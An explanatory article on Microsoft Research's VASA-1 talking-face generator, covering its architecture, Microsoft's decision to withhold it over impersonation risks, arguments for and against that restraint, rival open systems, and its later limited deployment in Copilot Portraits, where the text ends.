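# Microsoft Research's decision to withhold the VASA-1 talking-face generator

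## What VASA-1 does and what Microsoft kept back

VASA-1 is a talking-face generator, an AI model that turns one photograph of a face and one recording of speech into a video in which that face appears to speak the recorded words. Microsoft Research Asia, the company's research laboratory in Beijing, announced it in mid-April 2024. In the videos, the lips match the speech, and the face blinks, glances and changes expression, with the small head movements people make when they talk. The photograph and the voice can come from different people.

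A talking-face generator such as VASA-1 can make deepfakes, which are synthetic audio, images or video that make a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Microsoft's researchers published a paper about VASA-1 and a web page of sample videos, but they declined to let anyone outside the company use the model. They named impersonation as the risk and wrote that they would release nothing more until they were certain people would use the technology responsibly and "in accordance with proper regulations".

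*VASA-1* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has nine authors. Jiaolong Yang started and led the project, and Sicheng Xu, Guojun Chen and Yu-Xiao Guo were the main builders. The paper presents the model as a step towards avatars that can converse in real time. The name comes from "visual affective skills", the team's phrase for the ability to show feeling through the face.

### How the model animates a photograph

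When a person talks, some aspects of the face stay fixed, such as the shape of the nose, while others change, such as the angle of the head. VASA-1 separates the two, generates only the changing aspects from the audio, and recombines them with the fixed ones. The education company DeepLearning.AI explains how this works in *Expressive Synthetic Talking Heads*.

Four encoders perform the separation. Each is a neural network that turns an image into a code, a set of numbers that keeps the information a later stage needs. The "appearance" code is a three-dimensional representation of the face, and the "identity" code captures whose face it is. Both hold what stays fixed, while the other two codes hold what changes, namely head pose and facial dynamics, which covers the lips, the eyes and the rest of the expression. A fifth network, the decoder, generates an image from the four codes.

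The team trained the encoders and decoder together using eight loss terms. A loss is a score for how wrong the output is, and training adjusts the network to lower it. One term penalises differences between the decoder's picture and the original photograph. Another penalises differences between the identity codes of two pictures of the same person in different poses and with different expressions.

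Head pose is hard to separate from facial movement. In natural footage, a skewed mouth often comes with a tilted head, and the eyes tend to turn with the head, so a network can easily combine both in one code. The researchers addressed this by swapping codes between two frames, A and B, from a video of one person. They gave B the head pose of A and, separately, gave A the facial movement of B. Both operations should produce the same picture, with A's pose and B's expression, so the researchers used the difference between the two results as a loss term. Without this term, the model transferred sidelong glances and lopsided lips poorly.

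Another training loss helps stop a face from drifting towards someone else's when it borrows that person's movements. The researchers tested it on 5,400 clips in which one person's motion drove another person's picture. They compared the facial features in the output with those in the original photograph, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Adding the loss raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.80.

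So far, the system can take a face apart and rebuild it, but it needs a diffusion model to connect the face to sound. Diffusion models learn by adding random noise to real data and practising removing it. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up over a series of steps. Many image generators make pictures this way, but VASA-1 generates the two changing codes, which describe a sequence of head poses and facial movements that has not yet been turned into pixels. These codes are far smaller than video frames, which saves a great deal of computation.

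An existing speech model, Wav2Vec 2.0, converts the recording into a sequence of numbers, which guides the diffusion model at each step as it removes noise. The diffusion model also receives the audio and motion from just before the current stretch, so that a long speech comes out as one continuous performance. A user can specify where the eyes should look, how far the head should be from the camera, and which emotion the face should lean toward.

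How strongly the audio steers is adjustable. The model makes two predictions, one with the audio and one without, and then exaggerates the difference between them:

motion = (1 + λ) × (prediction with audio) − λ × (prediction without audio)

At λ = 0, the second prediction has no effect. Raising λ matches the lips more closely to the sound, but the team found that high values made the mouth move too much on loud passages and the head jitter during fast speech, so they chose 0.5.

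In the last stage, rendering, the decoder uses the fixed codes from the photograph and the codes generated for each moment to draw the frames one after another. Because the motion is encoded separately from the face, one performance can be applied to many faces. heise online's *VASA* highlighted a sample in which three women's faces speak the same text in unison.

Earlier systems animated the lips and other parts of the face separately. SadTalker, for example, generates lip, eye and head motions each on their own. But speech involves the whole face. Brows rise on a stressed word and the eyes wander during a pause, so parts animated separately can look wrong together even if each looks right alone. VASA-1's diffusion model generates all facial movement as a whole, alongside head movement, an approach the researchers call "holistic". In the researchers' own tests, the model beat SadTalker and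 two other earlier systems.

VASA-1 also handled material unlike anything in its training data, including paintings, singing and non-English speech. However, it handled people only down to the torso and did not properly model how hair and clothing bend and swing.

### Speed on a desktop PC

The researchers ran VASA-1 on a desktop computer with one Nvidia RTX 4090, then the most powerful graphics card sold to gamers. According to the *VASA-1* project page, the model produced video of 512 × 512 pixels at 45 frames a second when it had the whole audio recording in advance. When the audio was streamed live, it produced up to 40 frames a second after an initial delay of 170 milliseconds.

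Video calls commonly run at 30 frames a second or fewer, so a model that generates 40 can keep up with a live conversation. A delay of 170 milliseconds, about a sixth of a second, would pass for ordinary network lag. Cutting the standard 50 noise-removal steps to 10 could make motion generation five times as fast, with some loss of picture quality and liveliness.

Speed matters because a generator that works in real time weakens live video calls as a check against impersonation. A prerecorded deepfake can't answer questions, and someone who doubts a strange video message can call back and ask to see the sender's face. Since audio alone drives VASA-1, an impersonator would only need to speak into a microphone, whereas face-swapping software requires them to act in front of a camera.

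VASA-1 does not generate a voice, so anyone using it to impersonate a particular person would also need a voice-cloning program, a combination TechSpot raised at the time. That program and the network would each add to the 170-millisecond delay. The published figure therefore covers only the face animation, which had probably been the hardest part of a live impersonation to do convincingly from a single photograph.

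VASA-1 runs on a single desktop PC, so many people could use it to make convincing deepfakes, but only if they had access to the program.

### What the public received

The team held back the working system and published a good deal about how it works.

| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Architecture; training losses, described in prose; test results | Source code; "additional implementation details" |
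| Trained model | Nothing | Weights |
| Output | Sample videos of invented faces and the Mona Lisa | Online demo, API, product |

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machine, beyond the developer's control, and the developer cannot take them back. Offering an API, which lets outside programs use a model that stays on its owner's servers, gives up much less control because the owner can monitor customers and cut them off. The same is true of a demo. Microsoft refused to release any of these, including the API and demo it could have supervised.

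The team's statement lists "an online demo, API, product, additional implementation details, or any related offerings". It doesn't name code or weights, but "any related offerings" is broad enough to cover both, and outsiders found neither. The *VASA-1* page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, lists no models, datasets or demos linked to the paper. A reader asks in a comment there whether the model will come to the site or stay closed.

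Every portrait on the project page except the Mona Lisa came from the image generators StyleGAN2 or DALL·E 3, and the researchers stressed that they were not impersonating anyone real. In a clip that The Stack reproduced, the Mona Lisa performs "Paparazzi" with a voice credited to the actress Anne Hathaway. The team did, however, train and test the model on footage of real people, including celebrities. One of its two test sets consisted of 32 one-minute clips of 17 people, mostly taken from online coaching sessions and lectures.

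Xu and colleagues still published the research in the normal way, presenting it in a talk on 11 December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Specialists could therefore study the design in detail, but to use it they would have had to write the code, assemble the training videos and train the networks themselves.

### Where the refusal appears

Microsoft's release condition, that it would release nothing until its researchers were certain of responsible use, appears at the bottom of the project page but not in the paper. The responsible-AI section of the first preprint, from April 2024, does not include it. A later version has an appendix on societal impacts that shares two paragraphs almost word for word with the project page, on the dangers of impersonation and the benefits of the technology. The release condition comes directly after these paragraphs on the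 project page, but the appendix has a paragraph about detecting forged video there instead.

The page is hosted on GitHub Pages, a public hosting service, rather than on Microsoft's research website. Microsoft has owned GitHub since 2018, but an address there does not by itself identify a page as Microsoft's. There is little doubt that this one is, because the company's page for Microsoft Research's *VASA-3D* (2025), a later three-dimensional version of the model, embeds material from the same address.

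A second, shorter notice near the top of the project page calls VASA-1 "only a research demonstration" with "no product or API release plan", and attaches no condition. PetaPixel's *Microsoft’s VASA-1 AI Can Make Any Person’s Image Move and Speak* (2024), published on 19 April, followed the short notice and reported that Microsoft had no plans to release the model. The Decoder wrote without qualification that Microsoft would not release it. The Stack and TechSpot quoted the longer statement, and heise online paraphrased it, so their readers learned that Microsoft might one day drop its refusal.

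Not all of them made clear where the words came from. The Stack credited "a research post on April 15". TechSpot credited only "the researchers", so its readers could easily have thought the line came from the paper.

The location affects how far readers can rely on the promise. Earlier versions of a preprint stay on public record when authors revise it, whereas the owner of a web page can rewrite it at any time. The statement is also in the research team's voice: "we" have no plans, until "we" are certain. It sets no test for certainty, does not identify the regulations it refers to, and does not indicate whether Microsoft's product divisions had agreed to wait. Meta had been somewhat more specific the year before, when it withheld Voicebox, a model that could imitate a voice from a two-second sample. According to The Stack, Meta tied Voicebox's release to synthetic speech becoming easier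 to detect.

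## Microsoft's reasons and the case for withholding

Microsoft's researchers gave their reasons in three short paragraphs at the bottom of the *VASA-1* project page. The paragraphs describe the model's purpose and how people might abuse it, then its benefits, and finally the condition for releasing it.

### What the researchers wrote

Microsoft says the purpose is to animate "virtual AI avatars", not to mislead anyone. There is little reason to doubt that intent, but the model is not limited to invented faces. *VASA-1* defines the task as animating a photograph of "an arbitrary individual". The researchers trained the motion generator on two collections of footage of real people, one covering about 6,000 people and the other about 3,500. A photograph of a real person therefore suits the model at least as well as a computer-made portrait. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s new VASA-1 AI framework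 generates super-realistic talking heads* (2024) gave the example of someone uploading a headshot of Donald Trump and a clip of his voice to have him say anything.

The researchers acknowledge that people could misuse VASA-1 for impersonation, "like other related content generation techniques", and write that they oppose misleading or harmful content about real persons. Impersonation is the only harm they name. They don't mention fraud or elections, and they don't estimate how much damage a release might do. The argument that withholding one such tool changes little also starts from their comparison with other techniques.

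The researchers also cite benefits as a reason for doing the research: fairer access to education, help for people who have difficulty communicating, and companionship or therapeutic support. The evidence for these comes from other people's work, including a 2014 article on avatar therapy for patients who hear persecutory voices and a press release from an avatar company, DeepBrain AI, about users with disabilities. The team's own experiments measure lip and head movement and picture quality, and none of them tests whether a pupil learns more from an animated tutor. The benefits are plausible, but the work on VASA-1 doesn't establish how large they are. They still matter to the decision, because if they are real, people go without them for each month that VASA-1 is withheld. The researchers never weigh them against the harm.

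Taken literally, the release condition is impossible to meet, because no developer can be "certain" how strangers will use a tool. A company that held email to that standard would never have offered it. "Certain" has to mean something weaker, such as "confident enough", so it matters a great deal who decides. The team wrote "we", which gives no role to a regulator or an outside reviewer. It also didn't specify a test, which could have been an error rate for forgery detectors, for example, or a supervised trial with a few customers.

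"Proper regulations" is also vague. If the phrase means laws that already apply to the user, part of the condition was met when the researchers wrote it, since fraud was already illegal. If it means new rules for deepfakes, the researchers did not say which country's rules they meant, or whether a law must be in force or only passed.

Journalists drew opposite forecasts from the same sentence. BGR's *Microsoft VASA-1 AI Turns Photos Into Lifelike Talking Videos, And It's Insane* predicted commercial products "in the not-too-distant future", once rules against impersonation existed. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s VASA-1 AI video generation system can make lifelike avatars* predicted "a long wait", if Microsoft kept its word. SiliconANGLE left out the regulations and said only that Microsoft would wait until it was sure the technology would be used responsibly.

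### How close the videos came to real footage

The researchers had numbers to support one part of the statement, which said that the videos "still contain identifiable artifacts" and that measurements showed a gap between VASA-1's output and real video. Their tests comparing VASA-1 with the three earlier systems also included real footage.

| Measure | Best earlier system | VASA-1 | Real video |
|---|---|---|---|
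| Video distance (lower is better) | 209.8 | 105.9 | 29.2 |
| Head motion | 0.275 | 0.304 | 0.505 |
| Fit between head motion and speech (higher is better) | 0.441 | 0.468 | 0.588 |
| Lip-sync confidence (higher is better) | 6.17 | 8.84 | 7.64 |

The first row comes from the 32 one-minute clips of coaching sessions and lectures. The other rows come from 460 shorter clips, mostly interviews and news reports, from the public VoxCeleb2 collection. The team did not measure video distance on VoxCeleb2 because its picture quality varies and is often low.

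Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares two collections of clips. A neural network turns each clip into numbers that describe its look and movement, and FVD measures how far apart the two collections are in both average and spread. The researchers used 2,000 generated clips and 2,000 real ones, each 25 frames long. Real footage scores 29.2 instead of zero, presumably because any two samples of real clips differ a little. The best earlier system scores about 180 points above real footage, and VASA-1 closes about 104 points of that gap, a little under three-fifths. That is a large improvement, but FVD has no known threshold below which viewers stop noticing a fake.

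Head motion is the average change in head angle from one frame to the next. VASA-1's heads moved about 60% as much as real ones on VoxCeleb2 and 78% as much on the one-minute clips. A viewer might find such a head slightly stiff, but many real people also sit still in front of a webcam.

The third measure, which the team devised, scores how well head movements fit the speech. It is very sensitive to timing. When the researchers shifted real head movements by one frame against the sound, the score fell from 0.608 to 0.462, and a two-frame shift lowered it to 0.206. VASA-1 scored 0.468, close to the score for real footage with picture and sound one frame apart.

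VASA-1 scored higher than real people on lip-sync because its setting λ exaggerates the influence of the audio on the face. On the one-minute clips, real footage scored 7.19. VASA-1 scored 7.13 with λ for the audio at zero, 7.96 at the team's chosen value of 0.5, and 8.30 at 2. The scoring network gives higher scores to mouths that visibly match the sound, while real speakers mumble and swallow syllables. A score above the human one therefore indicates very regular articulation, which viewers would not necessarily find more convincing.

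No viewers took part in any of these tests, so the results don't show how many people VASA-1 would fool. Journalists who watched the samples disagreed. SiliconANGLE found unnatural movement very hard to discern, while Quartz noticed cartoonish teeth, most visible in slow motion. The researchers had also chosen which clips to show. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's VASA-1 takes AI-generated video one step closer* pointed out that some samples were weaker than others and that the real-time demonstration still fell well short of reality.

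Later research on other kinds of generated video suggests that people often miss such flaws. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them real, and asked which were real. The participants were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 79% of the time on clips that a model had animated from a still image, the technique closest to VASA-1's. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged about 16,000 generated clips and 1,800 real ones. They recognized generated clips 60.3% of the time and mistook real clips for generated ones 22.8% of the time. Neither study used talking faces, which people may examine more closely than landscapes or disaster scenes, and both tested newer generators than VASA-1.

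There is some tension in the statement, because Microsoft would have had little reason to withhold VASA-1 if anyone could spot its videos. The flaws in the videos and the decision to withhold the model are consistent if the flaws are visible to someone looking for them but not to a worried parent on the phone, or if the researchers expected the flaws to disappear. Inverse noted that the "1" in the name already implied a successor, and probably a better one.

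### The forgery detector

In the April 2024 preprint, the researchers said only that they were interested in using VASA-1 to advance forgery detection. By the time of the revised paper, they had trained a neural network to tell real videos from VASA-1's, and it was right 97.8% of the time.

They gave that result in one sentence, without the number of test videos or separate error rates for real and fake ones. They also didn't report how the detector copes with video that a messaging app has compressed. And accuracy alone can mislead when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform runs the detector on 100,000 videos, of which 1 in 1,000 is fake, and suppose the detector errs 2.2% of the time on real and fake videos alike:

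fakes correctly flagged = 100 × 0.978 ≈ 98

real videos wrongly flagged = 99,900 × 0.022 ≈ 2,198

share of flagged videos that are fake = 98 ÷ (98 + 2,198) ≈ 4%

The platform would get about 22 false alarms for every fake it caught. The detector would be far more useful where fakes are common. If a bank checked only calls that its staff already found suspicious, and one in ten was fake, about 83% of the calls the detector flagged would be fake. A tool like this can support an investigation, but a platform could not safely delete videos based on its results alone.

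The VASA-1 detector also covers only one generator, and an impostor who can't get VASA-1 will use another. In a second project, the team was adding VASA-1's videos to the training data for general forged-face detectors, in the hope that these would also catch fakes from other systems. The researchers reported an "obvious improvement" in early results but gave no figures and promised updates. If the improvement holds up, it gives Microsoft a reason to have built VASA-1 even without releasing it. It also shows a drawback of secrecy, since outside laboratories can't generate VASA-1 videos to train their own detectors or check the 97.8% figure.

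### The argument for restraint

People who favoured withholding VASA-1 pointed first to the timing of its announcement. India began voting in its general election on 19 April 2024, within days of the announcement, and the United States would choose a president in November. In January, New Hampshire voters had received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Quartz called Microsoft's caution "probably a good idea", citing the American election and the number of scams the technology made possible. Its writer thought large companies should do everything they could to limit the harm before fakery overran the internet.

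Fraudsters were also already using deepfakes. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a case in which a finance worker sent out about $25 million after a video conference with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The police believed the fraudsters had prepared the fakes in advance. VASA-1 works in real time, so it would have removed the need for that preparation. On this view, releasing it would have given a better tool to people already using deepfakes for fraud.

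A developer that regrets withholding a model can publish it the next day, having lost some time, but one that regrets publishing the weights cannot get them back. When the size of the harm is unknown, this difference favours waiting. The argument applies fully to weights and code but is weaker for an API or a demo. Microsoft could have switched those off, although the videos people had already made would have stayed in circulation. For an API or a demo, advocates of restraint can reasonably add that a photograph doesn't prove that the person in it agreed to appear in a video. Microsoft would have needed a way to check consent before opening even a supervised service, and the researchers described none.

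Waiting also gives detectors time to improve and legislatures time to act. TechRadar's writer thought airtight regulation was the best protection but doubted that every government would manage it in time. She was glad that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were all keeping their new video tools "tightly under wraps". Her relief depended on all three companies holding back, and the benefit of a delay shrinks quickly if other developers don't wait. The benefit also depends on someone using the time. Microsoft could work on detection itself, but its researchers had no control over legislation, and they set no date for reconsidering the decision. The election argument lost much of its force once the 2024 votes were over.

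Other outlets approved more briefly. BGR wrote that "thankfully" VASA-1 would not become a public product like ChatGPT, and Neowin called it good news that the researchers were aware of the risk. These quick reactions from technology journalists to striking videos are good evidence that withholding VASA-1 seemed sensible to informed outsiders in April 2024, but they contain no analysis of how much harm it would prevent.

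### Voicebox and Voice Engine

Microsoft was following a pattern that had begun with synthetic voices. Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 and was working on the detection problem that prevented its release. According to The Stack, Meta's method was to embed artificial fingerprints in the audio, signals that software could detect and that did not reduce sound quality. Meta did not release Voicebox, but in late 2023 it presented a successor, Audiobox, with a public demo that added an inaudible watermark to its output. To use their own voice in the demo, people had to read aloud a prompt that changed every few moments, which made it hard to submit a recording of someone else.

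OpenAI took a middle course in March 2024, a few weeks before Microsoft's announcement. Its Voice Engine could copy a voice from a 15-second sample. OpenAI gave it to a small group of partners, who had to get each speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. The company said it would use the results of these trials to decide whether to offer the model more widely. A year later, the model was still in limited preview.

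Microsoft allowed the least access of the three companies and gave the vaguest account of what would lead it to release its model. The VASA-1 team set no technical target, such as a fingerprint whose detection engineers could test. It also offered no trial with partners, which would have produced evidence about how people use the model.

Microsoft applied the same caution to voices in July 2024, when it withheld VALL-E 2, a model that imitates a person's speech. OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024) classed the case as a hazard, meaning that harm was plausible but had not yet occurred. Microsoft was now withholding its best research models for imitating both faces and voices.

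## The case that withholding achieved little

Kevin Surace, chair of the biometric authentication company Token, expected tools like VASA-1 to spread regardless of what Microsoft did. He told The Register that open-source work would make regulation of the technology "impossible in any case". Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it* repeated his remarks, along with other observers' jibe that building a video cloning tool and then warning people not to make deepfakes is like inventing dynamite and warning that it could blow things up.

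Surace called the technology's promise for personalised business messages "fabulous" and thought everyone would be using such tools within months or years. He overstated the point about regulation, because a law against fraud applies whatever software the fraudster used. But his argument also applies to withholding, because one company's refusal protects nobody if anyone can download an equivalent program. It therefore matters whether an equivalent existed and when it appeared.

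BGR reasoned that if Microsoft had built such a system, others must be working on one too. PC Gamer expected someone to copy the work soon, improve it and perhaps use it maliciously. According to ETCentric's *Microsoft's VASA-1 Can Generate Talking Faces in Real Time*, VentureBeat found that movement in some clips did not look smooth, which gave them away as AI-generated. If so, the model was less dangerous than Microsoft's statement implied.

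These reactions suggest three objections to Microsoft's decision: rivals would soon have matched VASA-1 anyway, the announcement caused alarm and explained how to build a similar model even though VASA-1 itself was withheld, and nobody outside the company could check the results.

### What people could already do in April 2024

The test for the objection about rivals is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. A rough way to write it is:

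added harm ≈ extra misuse per month × months until a free equivalent appears

Nobody has measured the extra misuse. Release dates give some idea of the number of months.

People could already make lip-synced fakes without VASA-1. The timeline in Microsoft's *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content* starts in July 2017, when researchers turned audio clips into realistic video of Barack Obama. By April 2024, people with no programming skills could use lip-sync tools from the video-generation companies Runway and Pika. Programmers could download SadTalker, which a commenter on Hugging Face named as the closest public code to VASA-1. Earlier that month, Tencent had released MuseTalk, a free program that redraws the mouth in existing footage fast enough for live use.

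VASA-1 was better than these tools. Neowin thought it beat every earlier one, and SiliconANGLE saw fewer flaws around the mouth than in the output of Runway's and Nvidia's tools. That improvement could change who becomes a victim. *Scale Is All You Need for Lip-Sync?* (Saunders, 2024) pointed out that a fake video had usually required several minutes of footage of the target, so most potential victims were people who already appeared in a lot of video. VASA-1 needed only a profile picture, but SadTalker also needed only one picture, so VASA-1's advantage over it was a more convincing result.

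For prerecorded clips, releasing VASA-1 would probably have added only modest risk. It would have added more for live calls, because no free program could turn one photograph and a voice into a convincing face that moved as a whole in real time. But impostors could instead use Deep-Live-Cam, a free program that became very popular on GitHub in August 2024. It puts the face from a single photograph onto whoever is sitting at the webcam. The impostor has to act the part, but that would hardly deter someone hoping to steal millions.

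### What it took to rebuild VASA-1

The April 2024 preprint described the design but left out details that would help someone copy it, including the size of the full system, the number of training clips, and the training hardware and time. The revised *VASA-1* paper of 31 October 2024 supplied them. The networks that take faces apart and rebuild them have about 200 million parameters, or learned numbers, and the diffusion model that generates movement has about 29 million. The researchers used roughly 500,000 clips. Training the face networks took a week on four Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation graphics cards, and training the diffusion model took another three days.

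If the researchers used the same four cards throughout, the total was:

4 cards × 10 days × 24 hours = 960 card-hours

At an assumed rental price of a dollar per card-hour, the final training run would have cost less than $1,000. That figure excludes failed experiments, collecting and cleaning the clips, and the salaries of the people who wrote the code. Still, the need for computing power clearly would not have stopped a determined imitator from reproducing VASA-1.

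In June 2024, Saunders estimated that Microsoft had 5 to 10 terabytes of private footage and predicted that universities would soon be unable to keep up with large companies in this field. But many university departments can afford four workstation cards.

Data was a bigger obstacle. One of the two training collections, VoxCeleb2, is public and contains 2,442 hours of video, by Saunders's count, much of it at low resolution. The other, which is sharper, is Microsoft's own, so an imitator would have needed a substitute, though perhaps with less footage. When the researchers trained the diffusion model on a tenth of the data, it still beat the three earlier systems on lip-sync and video quality, although the heads it generated moved less than those from two of the three. The researchers did not reduce the data for the face networks in that test, so it doesn't show that the whole system would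 work with a tenth of the footage.

At least one outsider tried to rebuild VASA-1 from the paper. SourcePulse's *VASA-1-hack* describes an experimental project that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, to help reverse-engineer the code. The project has 315 stars, a small number for AI software, from GitHub users who like it or want to follow it.

Seven months after Microsoft's announcement, a team at the Chinese company JD Health publicly released the code for *JoyVASA* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The system uses LivePortrait, an existing public model, for the work that VASA-1's face networks do, so the team had to train only the motion generator. They modelled it on VASA-1's, to produce head movement and all facial movement together, and trained it on 5,578 clips, about 1% of Microsoft's number.

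### Rival systems before and after

Alibaba announced EMO, which also animates one photograph from a recording, about two months before VASA-1. New Atlas judged VASA-1 the more realistic of the two in *Microsoft AI creates scary real talkie videos from a single photo*. EMO is much slower because it draws whole frames with Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, while VASA-1 generates compact motion codes. The table lists AniPortrait, which Tencent published in March 2024, and some of the main systems that followed VASA-1.

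| System | Date | Code and weights | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO (Alibaba) | February 2024 | Not released | Slow |
| AniPortrait (Tencent) | March 2024 | Public | Slow |
| VASA-1 (Microsoft) | April 2024 | Not released | Up to 40 frames a second, live |
| Hallo (Fudan University) | June 2024 | Public | Slow |
| JoyVASA (JD Health) | November 2024 | Public | Real-time speed left to future work |
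| Ditto (Ant Group) | Paper November 2024, code January 2025 | Public | Real time |
| Avatar IV (HeyGen) | May 2025 | Paid service | Finished clips, not live |
| Wan2.2-S2V (Alibaba) | August 2025 | Public | Slow |
| Live Avatar (Alibaba and others) | December 2025 | Public | About 20 frames a second on five data-centre cards |

The dates support BGR's guess that others were working on the same thing, but only partly support Surace. In April 2024, the only fast system was closed, and the open ones were slow. Nine months later, Ditto managed to be both open and fast by generating motion codes, as VASA-1 does. In 2025 Alibaba, which had kept EMO closed, released the weights of a model with 14 billion parameters. That model is about 60 times the size of VASA-1 and can animate much more of the body.

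It is harder to establish how these systems compare with VASA-1 in quality. Microsoft's paper calls EMO and AniPortrait promising but slow, and includes no measurements of either. Cao and colleagues tested JoyVASA against AniPortrait, Hallo and two other systems, using 100 clips of 50 people. On Fréchet Video Distance, where lower is better, JoyVASA scored 459, Hallo 559 and AniPortrait 623. Hallo matched lips to sound better, scoring 6.25 to JoyVASA's 4.85. VASA-1's Fréchet Video Distance of 106 came from different footage, so it can't be compared directly with these scores. Outside teams can't run VASA-1 on their own test clips, so they can only compare their videos with the samples Microsoft posted.

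The date of the first true equivalent to VASA-1 is uncertain. The first free system with a similar design arrived after seven months and the first free real-time one after nine, but either could have been worse.

### Alarm and a recipe

The announcement frightened people who would never have read the paper. Creative Bloq ran the headline *Microsoft's new AI tool is a deepfake nightmare machine*. New Atlas imagined false confessions, politicians endorsing policies they opposed, and scammers posing as a grandchild. The news agency AFP carried the story worldwide, and *Microsoft teases lifelike avatar AI tech but gives no release date* (Chapman, 2024) reported it alongside disinformation researchers' fears for a "pivotal election year".

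Some of this alarm may have been useful. A grandparent who has heard that software can make a photograph talk is more likely to hang up and ring back. But people who expect fakes also disbelieve real footage, and politicians caught on camera can exploit that. Nobody measured which effect was larger for VASA-1. Microsoft could have drawn less attention to VASA-1 by publishing the paper without a page of polished samples, though the samples were the best evidence that the method worked.

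There is firmer support for the complaint that Microsoft published its method while withholding the system. Cao and colleagues wrote that their motion generator was "akin to that proposed in VASA-1", and they put VASA in the name of their own system. They might have built something similar anyway, since SadTalker and other systems had already split the job into generating motion and then drawing the face. But they took the idea of generating all the movement together from Microsoft, which they could do because Microsoft had published it.

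The October revision makes the decision to withhold harder to defend. Microsoft had said it would not release "additional implementation details" until its condition was met, yet six months later the researchers published the parameter counts, the amount of data and the training time. They may have done so because NeurIPS asks authors to report the computing power their experiments needed. Would-be imitators couldn't write the code from these figures, but they could see that the project is affordable.

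### Results nobody else could check

Microsoft's researchers chose their own samples and devised one of the measures they used, and the strongest system they tested VASA-1 against, SadTalker, dates from 2023. None of this is unusual in machine learning. But reviewers generally judge a paper without running the model, and nobody outside Microsoft could try VASA-1 on an awkward photograph or a noisy recording.

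Journalists could examine only the clips Microsoft had posted. Inverse noticed rippling around the ears and warping when the head moved a lot. Because the developers had chosen these clips, the flaws suggest that an ordinary user's results would have been worse, though it is unclear by how much.

One objection is that Microsoft could have let outsiders test VASA-1 without giving them the weights. Independent researchers could have sent in photographs of consenting volunteers, and the team could have run the model itself and returned the videos for them to measure. Without such a check, the public had to take Microsoft's word that the model was good enough to be dangerous and that its flaws were still visible.

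### Can people spot the fakes, and are criminals using them?

If viewers could reliably recognise talking-face fakes, releasing another generator would matter less. The two 2026 experiments described earlier did not use talking faces, but older research covers faces better. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies with 86,155 participants. People recognised fake videos 57% of the time, with a margin of error that included 50%, the result of guessing. Most of those studies used fakes from before VASA-1, many of them face swaps, and the participants usually knew they were being tested, unlike a worried relative on the phone. Fakes from newer generators may well be harder to spot, but no result here isolates the effect of a system like VASA-1.

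The fraud figures are even less specific. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The total includes losses to people posing as tax officials, bank staff and relatives, most of whom need only a telephone or an email account. In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors were sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials, a scheme that doesn't involve a face.

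In March 2025, a finance director in Singapore transferred about $499,000 after a video call with what appeared to be the company's executives. The police recovered the money. The case resembles the $25 million theft in Hong Kong a year earlier. Public accounts of the two crimes don't name the software. The impostors could have used face-swapping, edited recordings or a talking-face generator, but not a released copy of VASA-1, because Microsoft hadn't released it.

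Criminals managed without VASA-1, which supports the sceptics, but nobody knows how many more would have tried with a better tool. Live fakes also seem to have stayed difficult for longer than the release dates suggest. The Microsoft product manager who blogs as ericlaw wrote in *Attack Technique* (August 2026) that it was "not too hard to shallowly fake a family member or close friend", and that faking a real-time conversation was possible but harder.

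### What a delay is worth

Defenders of the decision can accept most of this and still disagree with the conclusion, because delaying a tool by nine months spares the people it would have harmed in that time. Saunders took roughly this view. He thought that limiting access helped "for the short term", but that long-term safety would need regulation and reliable detection. One drawback he saw was that limiting access would concentrate the ability to make such videos in a few large companies.

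EMO's history suggests that a published method is a poor substitute for a working program. Alibaba opened a GitHub page for EMO without the code, and by June 2024 users had filed more than 200 requests, many of them pleading for it. If they could easily have rebuilt the system from the paper, they would have had less reason to wait for Alibaba.

Research code also reaches fewer people than a product. To run an open talking-face generator in 2024, a user typically had to install a programming environment, download several gigabytes of weights, and own or rent a powerful graphics card. A free web demo from Microsoft would have required a photograph and a browser, and the company could have advertised it on more than a billion Windows devices. Professional fraudsters could have used either. Schoolchildren, jealous former partners and people with a grudge are more affected by the difference,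 because they might try a website for five minutes but wouldn't spend a weekend fixing software errors.

This reply is most persuasive against releasing a free, open tool. The sceptics' timeline is also weakest for such a tool, because no free real-time equivalent existed in April 2024. The reply is less persuasive against a small trial with vetted customers, who would have been few and easy to trace.

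## How VASA-1 reached Copilot and Azure, and whether Microsoft's condition was met

Microsoft first let the public use VASA-1 on 29 September 2025, about seventeen months after announcing it. It did so through Copilot Portraits, an experiment in which people speak with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and an animated face answers. Photo Avatar, a service for business customers, followed in November 2025. In June 2026 Microsoft let those customers turn a photograph into a talking face without help from its staff. In each case Microsoft kept the model's weights on its own servers and could withdraw customers' access.

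### Copilot Portraits

Microsoft selected 40 faces in advance and made them look stylised instead of photographic. Users picked a face and a voice and started talking. The company opened the experiment to a limited number of adults in the United States, Britain and Canada, capped their time per session and per day, and clearly indicated that they were talking to an AI. Thurrott (2025) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called Portraits "very much a prototype".

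Microsoft presented the time limits as a way to encourage healthy use, so they address overuse of a companion, which the VASA-1 researchers had not mentioned in 2024. The design protected against impersonation because users could choose only from Microsoft's faces and Copilot generated the words.

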